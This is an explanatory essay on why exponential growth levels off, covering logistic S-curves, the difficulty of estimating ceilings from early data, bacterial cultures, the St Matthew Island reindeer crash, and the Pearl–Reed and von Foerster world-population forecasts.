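# Why exponential growth in technology does not continue indefinitely

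## Exponential growth, S-curves and the fixed-proportion argument

Exponential growth is growth by the same proportion in every equal interval of time. Savings at a fixed rate of compound interest grow exponentially, and so do bacteria while their food lasts. Some technologies have sustained exponential growth for much longer. For example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades.

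A population grows because its members reproduce and their offspring reproduce in turn, until food or space runs short. A technology grows because people improve what already exists by some proportion, and other people then improve the result in the same way. Animals need food, so a description of how a herd grows already suggests what will stop it. The description of how a technology grows includes no such limit. The limit may be very far away, or the description may be incomplete.

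### Growth with and without a ceiling

Write N for the size of a population and r for its growth rate per head, which is births minus deaths. The population then changes at the rate

dN/dt = rN

In exponential growth, the amount added per unit of time is a constant r times the amount already there. The quantity at time t is therefore N(t) = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting size. Its doubling time is ln 2 / r, however large it becomes. *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (Bartlett, 1978) gives an approximation for mental arithmetic, in which the doubling time in years is 70 divided by the percentage growth per year. At 5% a year, a quantity doubles in about 14 years and quadruples in about 28.

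In *Does population ecology have general laws?*, the ecologist Turchin (2001) explained that a population obeys this equation only while the environment each individual experiences, including crowding, stays constant. Turchin compared the rule to Newton's law of inertia, which describes how a body moves when no force acts on it. Nobody has seen such a body. Similarly, no population grows exponentially for long, because its growth changes the environment, leaving less food for each individual.

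The simplest equation that includes this effect is the logistic:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here K is the ceiling, or carrying capacity. While N is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When N reaches half of K, the growth rate per head has halved. This is the inflection point, where the amount added per unit of time is greatest. After that, growth slows and N levels off at K. This path is called an S-curve, or sigmoid.

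Turchin declined to call the logistic a law. The logistic model assumes that the growth rate per head falls linearly and immediately as the population rises. If the response lags, the population can overshoot its ceiling and then swing up and down. The exponential model is much more robust. Turchin could add age groups, random births and deaths, or migration across a landscape, and growth stayed exponential as long as crowding had no effect.

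### Finding the ceiling from early data

Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every period for as long as nothing holds it back. Its size under three assumptions about the ceiling is:

| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

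After five periods, the exponential has reached 32 and the logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 has reached 31. An observer whose measurements are off by 3% cannot tell the two curves apart, or tell a ceiling of 1,000 from one of 1,000,000. After ten periods, the exponential has reached 1,024 and the logistic 506. The difference is now obvious, but the logistic has just passed its inflection point, so the difference appears too late to be of much use in forecasting the slowdown.

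*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that, for S-curves in general, early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate and very little about the ceiling. After the inflection point, the reverse is true. The ceiling of a logistic curve is somewhat easier to estimate early because its proportional growth rate falls slightly from the start, which perfect measurements could in principle detect. The paper also considers a curve that grows at the full exponential rate until it reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. For that curve, even infinitely many perfect measurements from the lower half contain no information about the ceiling.

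Real measurements contain errors. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook ran a small simulation in which the forecaster knows that the curve is logistic and has to find only its ceiling, whose true value is 1. The fitting software found no answer with data from well before the inflection point, or with data right up to it. When the data extended to where the curve had reached 88% of its ceiling, the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. The test was harsh, because the random error Cook added was larger than the quantity itself at the left end of the curve. But his forecaster knew the right formula, which no real forecaster does.

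Sandberg and colleagues observed that people who fit S-curves also tend to err by placing the inflection point close to the present. In their simulated epidemic, the estimated date of the turn moved later with each new forecast until the real turn arrived. The same difficulty affects the current debate over whether AI progress is exponential or already slowing, the subject of *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026).

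A forecaster can sometimes work out the ceiling of an S-curve from knowledge that is not in the data. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* gives the example of a disease, which cannot infect more people than there are. The spread of a new product has a similar ceiling, because sellers eventually run out of people who don't have one. But a forecaster cannot use the size of the population to work out how good the product can become.

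### What a higher ceiling buys

Limits on growth can rise, and people who doubt that some growth will end often point to the last time one did. Bartlett used bacteria that divide once a minute to show how little time a higher limit can add. One bacterium goes into a bottle at 11:00, and the bottle is full at noon. It is only 3% full at 11:55 and half full at 11:59. If the bacteria find three more empty bottles at 11:59, they have four times as much space, but they fill all of it by 12:02.

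Multiplying the ceiling by a factor F delays the end of exponential growth by log₂F doubling times. A ceiling 1,000 times higher therefore allows only about ten more doublings (log₂1,000 ≈ 9.97). In the table, the quantity with a ceiling of 1,000 reaches half its ceiling just before period 10, and the quantity with a ceiling of 1,000,000 does so just before period 20.

Ten doublings take three centuries if each takes 30 years, but only 20 years if each takes two. *Exponential growth is the baseline*, an essay from The Roots of Progress, argues that the hard limits to economic growth are so distant that they might as well be infinite for almost all practical purposes. This is reasonable enough for an economy that grows by 3% a year, which would take about 470 years to reach even a limit at a million times its present size. A technology that doubles every two years would grow by the same factor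 in about 40 years.

Forecasters also benefit from the fact that the time needed to reach a ceiling grows only with the ceiling's logarithm. Someone who knows the growth rate but misjudges the ceiling by a factor of 1,000 will be wrong about the date growth reaches it by only about ten doubling times.

### The argument and its three versions

Why would a technology grow exponentially in the first place? A common explanation, the fixed-proportion argument, runs as follows:

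1. Each generation improves what it inherits by the same proportion.
2. Each generation takes the same length of time.
3. Therefore the technology improves exponentially.

If each generation of a technology multiplies its quality by the same factor g and takes time T, then quality after time t is Q(t) = Q₀g^(t/T). This is exponential growth at rate r = ln g / T. The conclusion follows from the premises, so any doubt must be about the premises, whose meaning depends on what counts as a generation.

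In the fixed-proportion argument, a generation can mean a generation of people. *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (Lienhard, 1979) takes it to be an engineer's productive career of about thirty years, in which engineers achieve the percentage improvement that they and their society have come to expect. In this version of the argument, the percentage stays constant because people keep expecting the same improvement.

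The fixed proportion can also apply to each generation of products. The chip industry's roadmap, ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003), assumed that each new generation would shrink the spacing of a chip's features to 0.7 times that of the previous one, which halves the spacing every two generations. This figure is closer to a plan, and companies organise their work around meeting it.

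The remaining version of the argument replaces generations with a constant share of resources that is reinvested in growth. The Roots of Progress gives the example of an economy that invests 10% of its resources each year and gets back 1.3 units for every unit invested. The gain is 0.3 on a tenth of the total, so the economy grows by 3% a year. The argument requires both the share and the return to stay constant, but people can decide only the share.

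One of these can hold while another fails. An industry might achieve its 0.7 shrink on schedule for many years, but only by spending a larger share of its income each time. A country might reinvest 10% every year and get less and less in return.

### Gain and generation time

When a technology improves by the same proportion each generation, its growth rate depends on how long a generation lasts as well as on the size of the improvement. Suppose every generation doubles the quality of a technology. Quality grows by 2.3% a year if a generation lasts 30 years, and by 41% a year if it lasts two. Over 30 years, the slower technology becomes twice as good and the faster one 32,768 times as good.

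The ITRS chip roadmap gives a less extreme example. It calculates that if each product generation shrinks feature spacing to 0.7 times its previous value, spacing falls by 10.9% a year with three years between generations and by 15.9% a year with two. After twelve years, the three-year cycle has cut the spacing to a quarter and the two-year cycle to an eighth, although every generation achieves the same proportional shrink.

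For growth to stay exponential, both the proportional gain per generation and the time each generation takes have to hold steady. If the gain halves each time, from 100% to 50% to 25% and so on, the technology never gets beyond about 4.8 times its starting level, and growth levels off even without a physical shortage. If every generation still doubles the technology's level but takes twice as long as the one before, growth is linear. Generation times can also shrink, as they might if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Growth is then super-exponential, meaning that the proportional rate rises. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) names hyperbolic growth, whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date, as one possible form.

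### Why should the proportion hold?

The fixed-proportion argument shows that growth is exponential for as long as the proportion stays fixed. Why it should stay fixed, and for how long, is a separate question, and the answer is different for populations and technologies.

The economist Jones, in *Growth and Ideas*, proposed testing whether the amount added doubles when the stock of whatever is growing doubles and everyone's behaviour stays the same. For people the natural answer is yes, since twice as many people with the same habits have twice as many children. Turchin imagined a contrasting world in which spontaneous generation was real and dirty laundry bred mice. The number of new mice would depend on the amount of laundry, so a small population of mice would grow linearly. Populations grow exponentially because organisms come only from other organisms.

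Improvements come partly from earlier improvements. In the growth model of Romer (1990), an engineer today produces more new designs than an equally educated engineer did a century ago, because today's engineer can draw on everything people have worked out since. Romer made the output of new designs exactly proportional to the stock of existing ones, so growth in his model never has to end. He acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model." He chose the assumption partly for convenience and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing. He wrote that whether they would eventually run out was an empirical question that this kind of theory could not resolve.

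Jones questioned the assumption that the growth of ideas is exactly proportional to the existing stock. Let A be the stock of ideas and suppose that, for a fixed research effort, it grows as dA/dt = cA^φ, where c is a constant. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. If φ is even slightly less than 1, the proportional growth rate falls towards zero, and if it is slightly more, A becomes infinite in finite time. φ could be above zero, because old knowledge helps with new problems, or below zero, because the easy discoveries are made first. If φ is zero, each researcher has a constant number of ideas and the stock grows linearly. Jones found little intuitive or empirical support for a φ of 1. The reinvestment argument has the same weakness, because he put the corresponding exponent for physical capital alone at about one third.

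Jones accepted that exponential growth was real. The United States had grown at a steady exponential rate for 125 years, and any model that reproduces this needs an equation in which something grows very nearly in proportion to its size. Jones preferred to apply that equation to population. More people means more researchers, and a growing number of researchers can keep technology growing exponentially even when each new idea is harder to find. If he is right, the steady proportional growth of technology comes at least partly from the steady proportional growth of population, and technology depends on a supply of researchers as a living population depends on food.

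All exponential growth must stop at some point, so that fact alone doesn't help a forecaster predict when a particular trend will end. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends understanding the process that generates a trend before predicting its end. The same questions help with this for bacteria, clocks, solar panels and AI. What kept the proportion constant, and did the generation time also hold steady? What ran short first, or could run short? Did forecasters at the time see the end coming, predict it too early, or miss it?

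## Bacteria and reindeer, whose numbers are limited by food

### Malthus and Verhulst

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, the English clergyman Thomas Malthus (1798) argued that an unchecked population grows exponentially while its food supply grows only linearly. He assumed that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, roughly as the population of the United States had. He also assumed that every 25 years British farmers could increase their output by as much as the whole country produced in 1798, which he considered generous.

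On these figures, seven million people with just enough to eat would become 14, 28, 56 and 112 million over a century, while the food would be enough for only 14, 21, 28 and 35 million. The population could never reach 112 million, because 77 million of those people would have no food. Fewer births or more deaths have to check its growth long before then.

Malthus's argument depends mainly on its premise about food. Wheat and sheep can reproduce much faster than people do, even when nothing checks human population growth. Food would never run short if harvests could keep multiplying as fast as the population, but they can't, because crops need land and the amount of land is limited. The exact rate at which farming improves matters much less. If each 25-year step added ten times as much food as Malthus allowed, the population would still outgrow its food within 150 years, instead of within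 50.

Malthus put the growth into numbers but described the checks only in words. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst combined the two in 1838, in what History of Information's *Pierre François Verhulst Presents a Mathematical Model of a Continuously Growing Population* describes as the simplest model of a growing population with an upper limit. Verhulst started from exponential growth and subtracted a term for the checks. He had no theory of what that term should be, so he chose the simplest form that rises faster than the population itself, its square:

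dN/dt = mN − nN²

Growth stops when the two terms are equal, at N = m/n. Writing r for m and K for m/n gives the logistic equation of the previous section. Verhulst also introduced the name "logistic", in his 1845 memoir *Recherches mathématiques sur la loi d'accroissement de la population*.

In *The Struggle for Existence*, the Soviet biologist Gause (1934) interpreted (K − N)/K in the equation as the share of "still vacant places". When a quarter of the places are full, the population grows at three quarters of its potential rate. Gause wanted to study such processes under strict laboratory control, and single-celled organisms suited this better than mice or fish. His cultures of the single-celled *Paramecium*, which he regularly fed with fresh bacteria, became the standard illustration of a smooth S-curve.

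*Paramecium* also provided an early example of why a species' growth rate is a poor guide to how well it does near its population limit. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster while there was room, but *P. aurelia* better tolerated the waste products that build up in a crowded culture.

A good logistic fit doesn't show what limits a population, either. Mallet's 2012 paper *The Struggle for Existence*, which shares its title with Gause's book, describes derivations of the logistic equation from resource use, from competition for space, and from births and deaths. Finding the cause of a limit therefore requires studying the population's surroundings as well as its growth curve.

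### What keeps bacteria doubling

Bacteria are well suited to studying how food limits growth, because an experimenter decides what is in the broth. *The Growth of Bacterial Cultures* (Monod, 1949) reviews what microbiologists had learned from measuring that growth. A typical culture starts with a lag, while the cells adjust to their new medium. It then grows exponentially, slows, stops, and eventually declines.

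Monod thought it reasonable to suppose that the relative amounts of all the enzymes and other substances in the cells stay constant during the exponential phase. Each division then produces two cells with the same machinery, in a medium that has barely changed, so the next division takes as long as the last. The population therefore grows by a fixed proportion in each period, and nothing has to be discovered or decided for that proportion to hold.

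Monod knew of one clear exception, a strain of *Bacillus subtilis* that needed the drug streptomycin to grow. Without the drug, it kept growing for over four hours, but linearly instead of exponentially. Monod thought the cells had stopped making one essential enzyme. Everything else in them could still multiply, but the fixed amount of that enzyme limited how fast they grew. Growth is exponential only if everything essential to it also grows, or is too abundant to limit it.

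How fast the cells divide depends on how much food surrounds them. Let C be the concentration of an essential nutrient and R the number of doublings per hour. Monod found that a simple formula fitted the measurements:

R = R_max × C / (C_half + C)

R_max is the fastest rate the cells can reach on that nutrient, and C_half is the concentration at which they grow half as fast. For the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* on glucose, R_max was 1.35 doublings per hour, or one every 44 minutes, and C_half was only about 4 milligrams per litre. At nine times that concentration, the bacteria grow at 90% of their maximum rate, so adding more glucose can speed them up only slightly.

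More food does produce more bacteria in the end. If the nutrient is the only thing in short supply, the final crop G is proportional to the amount supplied:

G = YC

Y is the yield, the mass of bacteria that each unit of nutrient produces. (Monod wrote K for the yield, but here K already stands for the ceiling.) The table gives measurements that Monod reported for purple bacteria fed on acetate. The last column adds the calculated number of times a culture starting at 0.001 milligrams per millilitre would have to double to produce each crop.

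| Acetate supplied (mg/ml) | Final crop (mg/ml) | Crop per mg of acetate | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 7.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 8.5 |
| 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 9.5 |
| 3.0 | 1.12 | 0.37 | 10.1 |

Doubling the acetate from 0.5 to 1.0 doubles the crop but extends growth by only one doubling time. Six times as much acetate allows fewer than three extra doublings. The arithmetic is the same as in Bartlett's bottles, except that this food supply was measured rather than imagined.

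### An end with little warning

Monod noted that the slowing phase of a culture is often too short to notice, which surprises people who expect a logistic curve. The two formulas together explain why this phase can be so short.

*E. coli* in a medium with 200 milligrams of glucose per litre, fifty times C_half, start out growing at 98% of their maximum rate. They still grow at 96% of it when they have eaten half the glucose, and at 83% when a tenth is left. A logistic population, by contrast, has lost half its growth rate per head by the time it reaches half its ceiling. Although the bacteria have barely slowed when half the glucose is gone, the rest will last them little more than one further doubling, about 45 minutes.

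The growth curve therefore looks like a steady exponential until the last hour. But someone who had measured the glucose, the yield and the number of cells at the start could have predicted, before the first division, how large the population would get and when it would stop growing.

Growth that stops can also start again. When Monod gave *E. coli* a mixture of the sugars glucose and sorbitol, the culture grew exponentially, almost stopped, and then grew exponentially a second time. He called this diauxie. The evidence indicated that the bacteria used up the glucose before they turned to the sorbitol, because glucose suppressed the formation of the enzyme needed to use sorbitol. In three cultures with the same total amount of sugar but different mixtures, the growth in the first round was proportional to the amount of glucose, and the growth in the second to the amount of sorbitol. Someone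 who looked only at the pause would have concluded that the culture had reached its ceiling, but a chemical analysis of the medium would have shown that sorbitol remained.

### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer, 24 of them female, on St Matthew, a tundra island in the Bering Sea where it ran a wartime radio station. The reindeer were an emergency food supply for the men at the station. The men soon left, and the reindeer remained on the 128-square-mile island with no wolves and almost no hunters.

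Klein and Whisenhant (1958), in *Saint Matthew Island Reindeer-Range Studies*, reported on a visit in the summer of 1957. They estimated the herd at 1,350, which meant it had grown by an average of 34% a year for 13 years. The animals were fat and unusually large. In summer they had plenty of sedges and other plants to eat, but in winter they could feed only where the wind kept the snow thin, and there they lived mainly on lichen. Where no reindeer had grazed, the lichen formed a mat three to four inches thick. On the main winter range it was seldom more than an inch thick, broken up and loose on the ground.

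Klein and Whisenhant concluded that the herd would soon saturate its range. They suspected from the number of fawns that growth had already passed its inflection point. Because removing the animals was impractical, they recommended leaving them alone and recording "the expected crash decline".

The herd then more than quadrupled. When David Klein returned in 1963, he found 6,000 reindeer, which means the herd had grown 28% a year since his first visit. The lichen on the old winter range was almost gone. Adult females weighed 38% less than in 1957 and adult males 43% less, although this only brought them down to the weight of ordinary domestic reindeer. *Note to File* (Lee, 2023) reproduces Klein's later account, published in 1968.

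In the summer of 1966 Klein found 42 animals alive and the skeletons of the rest scattered over the island. He used the state of the bones and the ages of the survivors to date the deaths to the winter of 1963–64. The marrow cavities contained no fat, which meant the animals had starved. Only one of the survivors he identified was male, and it was probably infertile. The remaining reindeer died over the next decade or so, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer*.

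### Living on the stock

The herd could grow so far beyond what the island could support because the reindeer began with many years' growth of lichen, which grows very slowly. Until that store ran out, they could eat more lichen each year than grew back. The herd's growth did not have to slow before then, since a reindeer gets as much from lichen that took twenty years to grow as from lichen that grew this year.

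Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly growth of lichen can feed 1,000 reindeer, and the accumulated store equals twenty years of that growth. A herd that passes 1,000 and keeps growing by 30% a year will exhaust the store in the eighth year, when there are about 8,000 reindeer. The yearly growth will then feed at most 1,000 of them, and probably fewer, because the herd has eaten the plants from which new lichen would grow. If the store had been twice as large, it would have run out in the tenth year, only two years later, and the fall would have been much worse because the herd would have reached almost 14,000.

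Ecologists call this overshoot. It happens only when a growing population can use up a resource faster than the resource recovers, and the shortage takes time to reduce the population. Bacteria in a flask also live on a stock of food, but when it runs out they can stop dividing and survive for a while. Reindeer, including all those born when food was plentiful, have to eat every winter to stay alive.

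So a smooth S-curve needs special conditions. Food has to arrive at a steady rate, however much the population has already eaten. Crowding has to reduce births or increase deaths immediately, and the population must not damage the source of its food. Gause created these conditions by feeding his *Paramecium* himself. Most natural populations don't meet the assumptions of the logistic model, which the University of British Columbia's *Population Growth* lists as including constant food, a constant environment, and no disease or other species.

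Klein mentioned that reindeer introduced to the island of South Georgia, where winters were milder than on St Matthew, had apparently stabilised at about 4,000. He suspected that populations level off more gently when several things limit them, such as predators and competitors as well as food. Mainland caribou also migrate, so they can leave a pasture before they ruin it. The reindeer on St Matthew were limited only by food and could not leave the island.

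### Hunger or the weather

Biologists still disagree about what killed the herd. Klein blamed a combination of depleted lichen, too many animals, the reindeer's poor condition after a summer of competition, and an extremely snowy winter. Miller, Barry and Calvert (2005), in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, argued that the weather alone was enough to kill them.

Klein had reported that the number of fawns per 100 cows fell from 75 in 1957 to 60 in 1963, a sign that growth was slowing. Miller and colleagues traced the 75 to a small, unrepresentative sample. The full estimate for 1957 was 60, the same as in 1963. They also pointed out that the herd could have grown unusually fast in its first two years, when most of it was female, and then by a steady 28% a year, without slowing, until the crash.

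They added that a real food shortage should have caused a decline over several years. On St Paul, another island in the Bering Sea, a similar boom in reindeer took 12 years to collapse. In the Canadian Arctic, caribou herds had lost half or more of their animals in a single bad winter, at densities far too low for overgrazing to be the cause.

This seems convincing about the growth rate but less so about the lichen. Nobody recorded the snow on St Matthew that winter, but on Nunivak, about 250 miles away, it was the deepest in 20 years. Klein noted that the managed herd there suffered considerable losses but did not collapse. This suggests that weather alone did not cause the collapse on St Matthew, though the two islands could easily have had different ice and snow. Klein kept to his mixed explanation. *Lichen Recovery Following Heavy Grazing by Reindeer Delayed by Climate Warming* (Klein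 and Shulski, 2009) states that the reindeer overexploited the lichen and that extreme weather made the die-off worse.

For forecasting, the dispute is mostly about when the herd would stop growing. Miller and colleagues agreed that the herd was destroying its lichen and that food would eventually have limited it. But if they are right, no one could have predicted from the herd's growth that 1963 would be its last good year.

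### Measuring the limit in advance

In 1957, when the herd was still growing fast and in excellent health, Klein and Whisenhant correctly identified the resource it was running out of and expected a crash. Their forecast was much better than one they could have made by only fitting a curve to the herd's size. They were wrong about how soon growth would slow, because only that part of their forecast relied on the shape of the growth curve.

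Two density figures give different ceilings for the reindeer herd on St Matthew. An earlier study had put the largest safe density at 10 to 16 reindeer per square mile, which on St Matthew means between about 1,300 and 2,000 animals. The herd on St Paul reached 49 per square mile just before it began to collapse, and that density would give St Matthew about 6,300 animals, very close to the actual peak of 6,000. The agreement may be partly luck, since the islands differ and their herds declined in different ways. The lower density is what the range can sustain, while the higher one is what a herd can reach while it eats the range's food reserves. A forecaster who knows only the sustainable level will tend to predict an end to growth too early.

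Biological limits are comparatively easy to forecast because someone can often identify the limiting resource and measure it while it is still plentiful. A botanist can measure the depth of a lichen mat, and a chemist can weigh acetate. Monod also found that the crop per unit of nutrient hardly changed for a given strain and compound, so a few small experiments are enough to predict the result of a larger one.

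Even in a flask, the proportional rule holds only while the chosen nutrient is scarce enough to run out before something else stops growth. Monod listed three common reasons for growth to stop: the nutrients run out, toxic products accumulate, or the chemical balance of the medium changes, especially its acidity. Someone who extended the acetate table to a hundred times the concentration would probably predict far too many bacteria, because their waste would stop growth before the acetate ran out. Monod warned that the size of the crop is "uninterpretable" when the limiting factor is unknown or when several act together.

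In the wild, the most obvious resource may not be the one that limits a population. Gause cited a report from the early settlement of Illinois, where deer increased to about three times their original number within ten years after settlers had killed roughly half the wolves. Food had evidently not been limiting the deer.

Sometimes something outside the system stops the growth. In 1937 people released two male and six female pheasants on an island off the coast of Washington State, and for five years the birds multiplied exponentially. The University of British Columbia calculates that at that rate there would have been 7 million of them by 1950, and that by the time it made this calculation they would have weighed 3,000 times as much as the Earth. The ornithologist David Lack thought the figures showed that the increase was slowing and about to stop. Nobody found out whether he was right,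 because the military occupied the island and shot many of the birds.

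## World population and the forecast that it would become infinite in November 2026

The lichen on St Matthew Island grew no faster when more reindeer needed it. People, however, can clear land, breed better crops and make fertiliser, so the number of people the land can feed has risen along with the population. This makes the limit on human population much harder to estimate in advance than the limit on a reindeer herd. Two well-known forecasts failed for this reason, one too low and the other too high. The first was a fixed ceiling for the United States, calculated from its past growth, which the country passed within fifty years. The second included no ceiling, and its formula gave an infinite world population on Friday 13 November 2026.

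### A ceiling of 197 million

In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed, of Johns Hopkins University, rediscovered the logistic equation without knowing of Verhulst's work. Shulman (1997), in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, reproduces their argument. They warned that fitting a curve to past counts cannot by itself reveal the law behind the growth, so they began with the hypothesis that growth slows as people use up an area's capacity to support them. They then looked for the logistic curve that best matched the 13 US censuses from 1790 to 1910. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, gave the result as

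N = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32e^(−0.0313x))

where N is the population in millions and x is the number of years since 1780. The ceiling K is therefore 197.27 million, and the growth rate in an empty country is about 3.1% a year. The curve came within 4% of all 13 censuses, although it has only three adjustable numbers.

The table compares its forecasts with later censuses, in millions. The third column comes from a new curve that Pearl and colleagues fitted after the 1940 census. The counts from 1950 onwards are from *U.S. Population Data*.

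| Year | Forecast from data to 1910 | Forecast from data to 1940 | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | – | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | – | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | – | 131.4 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |
| Ceiling | 197.3 | 184.0 | |

The forecast was very accurate for twenty years. In 1940 it was 3.7% too high, because growth had slowed during the Depression. A new curve, which used thirty more years of data, lowered the ceiling to 184 million and made the estimate worse. The baby boom then added some 40 million Americans in the 15 years after World War II, according to TIME's *Welcome Decline*. The country passed the revised ceiling in the early 1960s and the original one a few years later.

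Pearl and Reed had data only from the lower half of their curve. The population in 1910 was 47% of the ceiling they calculated, and their formula puts the inflection point in 1914, four years after their last census. Growth had slowed by then, from 35% in the 1790s to 21% in the 1900s. In the logistic formula, growth slows only because the country is filling up, but American families had also been getting smaller throughout the nineteenth century. Pearl and Reed's estimate of how many people the land could hold therefore depended partly on the change in family size. A logistic fitted to every census up to 2000 gives a ceiling of 442.5 million, more than twice theirs.

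Pearl and Reed attached a condition to their forecast: a population keeps to its curve only if there is no serious change in its climate, economy or society. The condition is reasonable, but serious changes are common over a century, so it leaves a forecaster with little to rely on. The British statistician Udny Yule, whose 1925 address Shulman also reproduces, suggested that a farming country might move to a new logistic curve when it develops industry. In that case each ceiling applies only to one kind of economy, and the next ceiling depends on inventions that nobody has made yet.

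A more detailed method did not solve the problem. In 1927 the demographer Whelpton projected births, deaths and migration separately. His forecast was 4.6% too high for 1940 and 4.3% too low for 1955, because he foresaw neither the low birth rates of the Depression nor the baby boom that followed.

Pearl also drew a curve for the whole world. According to TIME's *Flattened Population*, he expected the population, then about 2.1 billion, to level off at 2.6 billion some 160 years later. But by 1960 it had already reached about 3 billion. According to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, Pearl and others proposed a series of limits on the human population, which grew past each one without stopping.

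### A hyperbola instead of a ceiling

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. In November 1960, he and two students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* titled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*.

They accepted the logistic curve for creatures such as fruit flies in a milk bottle, which can only compete for what is there. People can communicate and form coalitions, and von Foerster's group imagined a population so closely linked that it acts as a single player in a game against nature. A larger population may make a stronger player. The growth rate per head could then rise as the population grows, instead of falling. They wrote this as

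dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

and estimated the constants from 24 published figures for world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best value of k was 0.99. If k is exactly 1, the equation becomes dN/dt = aN², and a population twice as large has twice the proportional growth rate. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. From November 1960, the first would take 33 years, the next 16½, the next about 8, and so on. However many of these shrinking periods follow one another, they never add up to more than 66 years, so the population becomes infinite by the end of that time. With the fitted constants, the population in year t is

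N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The date 2026.87 falls in the middle of November 2026, and its margin of error was five and a half years either way. The choice of day was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, published that day, quoted the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who pointed out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The formula fitted almost two thousand years of population data with a typical error of 7%. Its predictions also seemed to converge on a date. Von Foerster's group calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

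The next table compares the formula's mid-year values with the actual population, in billions. The actual figure for 1987 is the milestone that Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerung wächst bis 2084 auf 10,3 Milliarden* (2026) dates to 11 July of that year, and the one for 2026 is the UN estimate reported in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026).

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
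| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

For three decades the world had slightly more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby checked the formula in *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (*Science*, September 1987). The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says the population began to fall behind the formula in about 1993.

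The trend had broken long before that. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just after the paper came out. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* puts the change at about 1966. The population was then growing by about 2% a year, while the formula required only 1.6%, so the population rose above the curve. Actual growth then slowed while the growth required by the formula kept rising, but the curve did not catch up until the early 1990s. Anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the formula was working for more than 25 years after the trend had changed, though the growth rates would have shown the problem much sooner.

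Someone could have known in 1960 that the formula had to fail, because it eventually requires more births than are biologically possible. The growth rate it requires is 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which reaches 26% a year at the start of 2023. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the world's population, so each would have needed to have a baby about once a year, even if nobody died. This limit shows only that the formula had to fail by the early 2020s, and it failed thirty years earlier for a different reason.

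The date was also less certain than the stated margin of error suggests. *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets visitors adjust the constants, mentions that a doomsday around 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well. The margin of five and a half years applies only if the formula is right.

### More people, more ideas, more food

A general belief in cooperation is a weak explanation for a rising growth rate. The economist Michael Kremer offered a more definite mechanism in 1993. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), which studies similar formulas for AI, summarises Kremer's finding that over the last million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size at the time.

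A simplified version of Kremer's model needs two assumptions. Let A be the level of technology.

1. There are as many people as the technology of the time can feed, so N = bA, where b is a constant. This is Malthus's assumption.
2. Every person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and everyone can use it. Each person therefore adds the same small proportion c to technology, which grows as dA/dt = cNA.

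The second assumption depends on a special property of ideas. A field that feeds one village cannot also feed another, but a better plough design is as useful to a million farmers as to a thousand. Twice as many people have twice as many ideas, and each idea still improves everyone's harvest by the same proportion. Technology therefore grows at the proportional rate cN. By the first assumption the population grows at the same rate, which gives

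dN/dt = cN²

This is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1, but here it requires only that people copy one another's inventions, not that they act as a single player.

The result holds even if ideas become harder to find. In Jones's notation from the first section, let technology grow as dA/dt = cNA^φ. With a fixed number of people and a φ of 0.5, the proportional growth rate would fall towards zero. But here better technology feeds more people, and substituting bA for N gives dA/dt = cbA^1.5. The additional people more than make up for the greater difficulty of each discovery, and because the exponent is greater than 1, A still becomes infinite in finite time.

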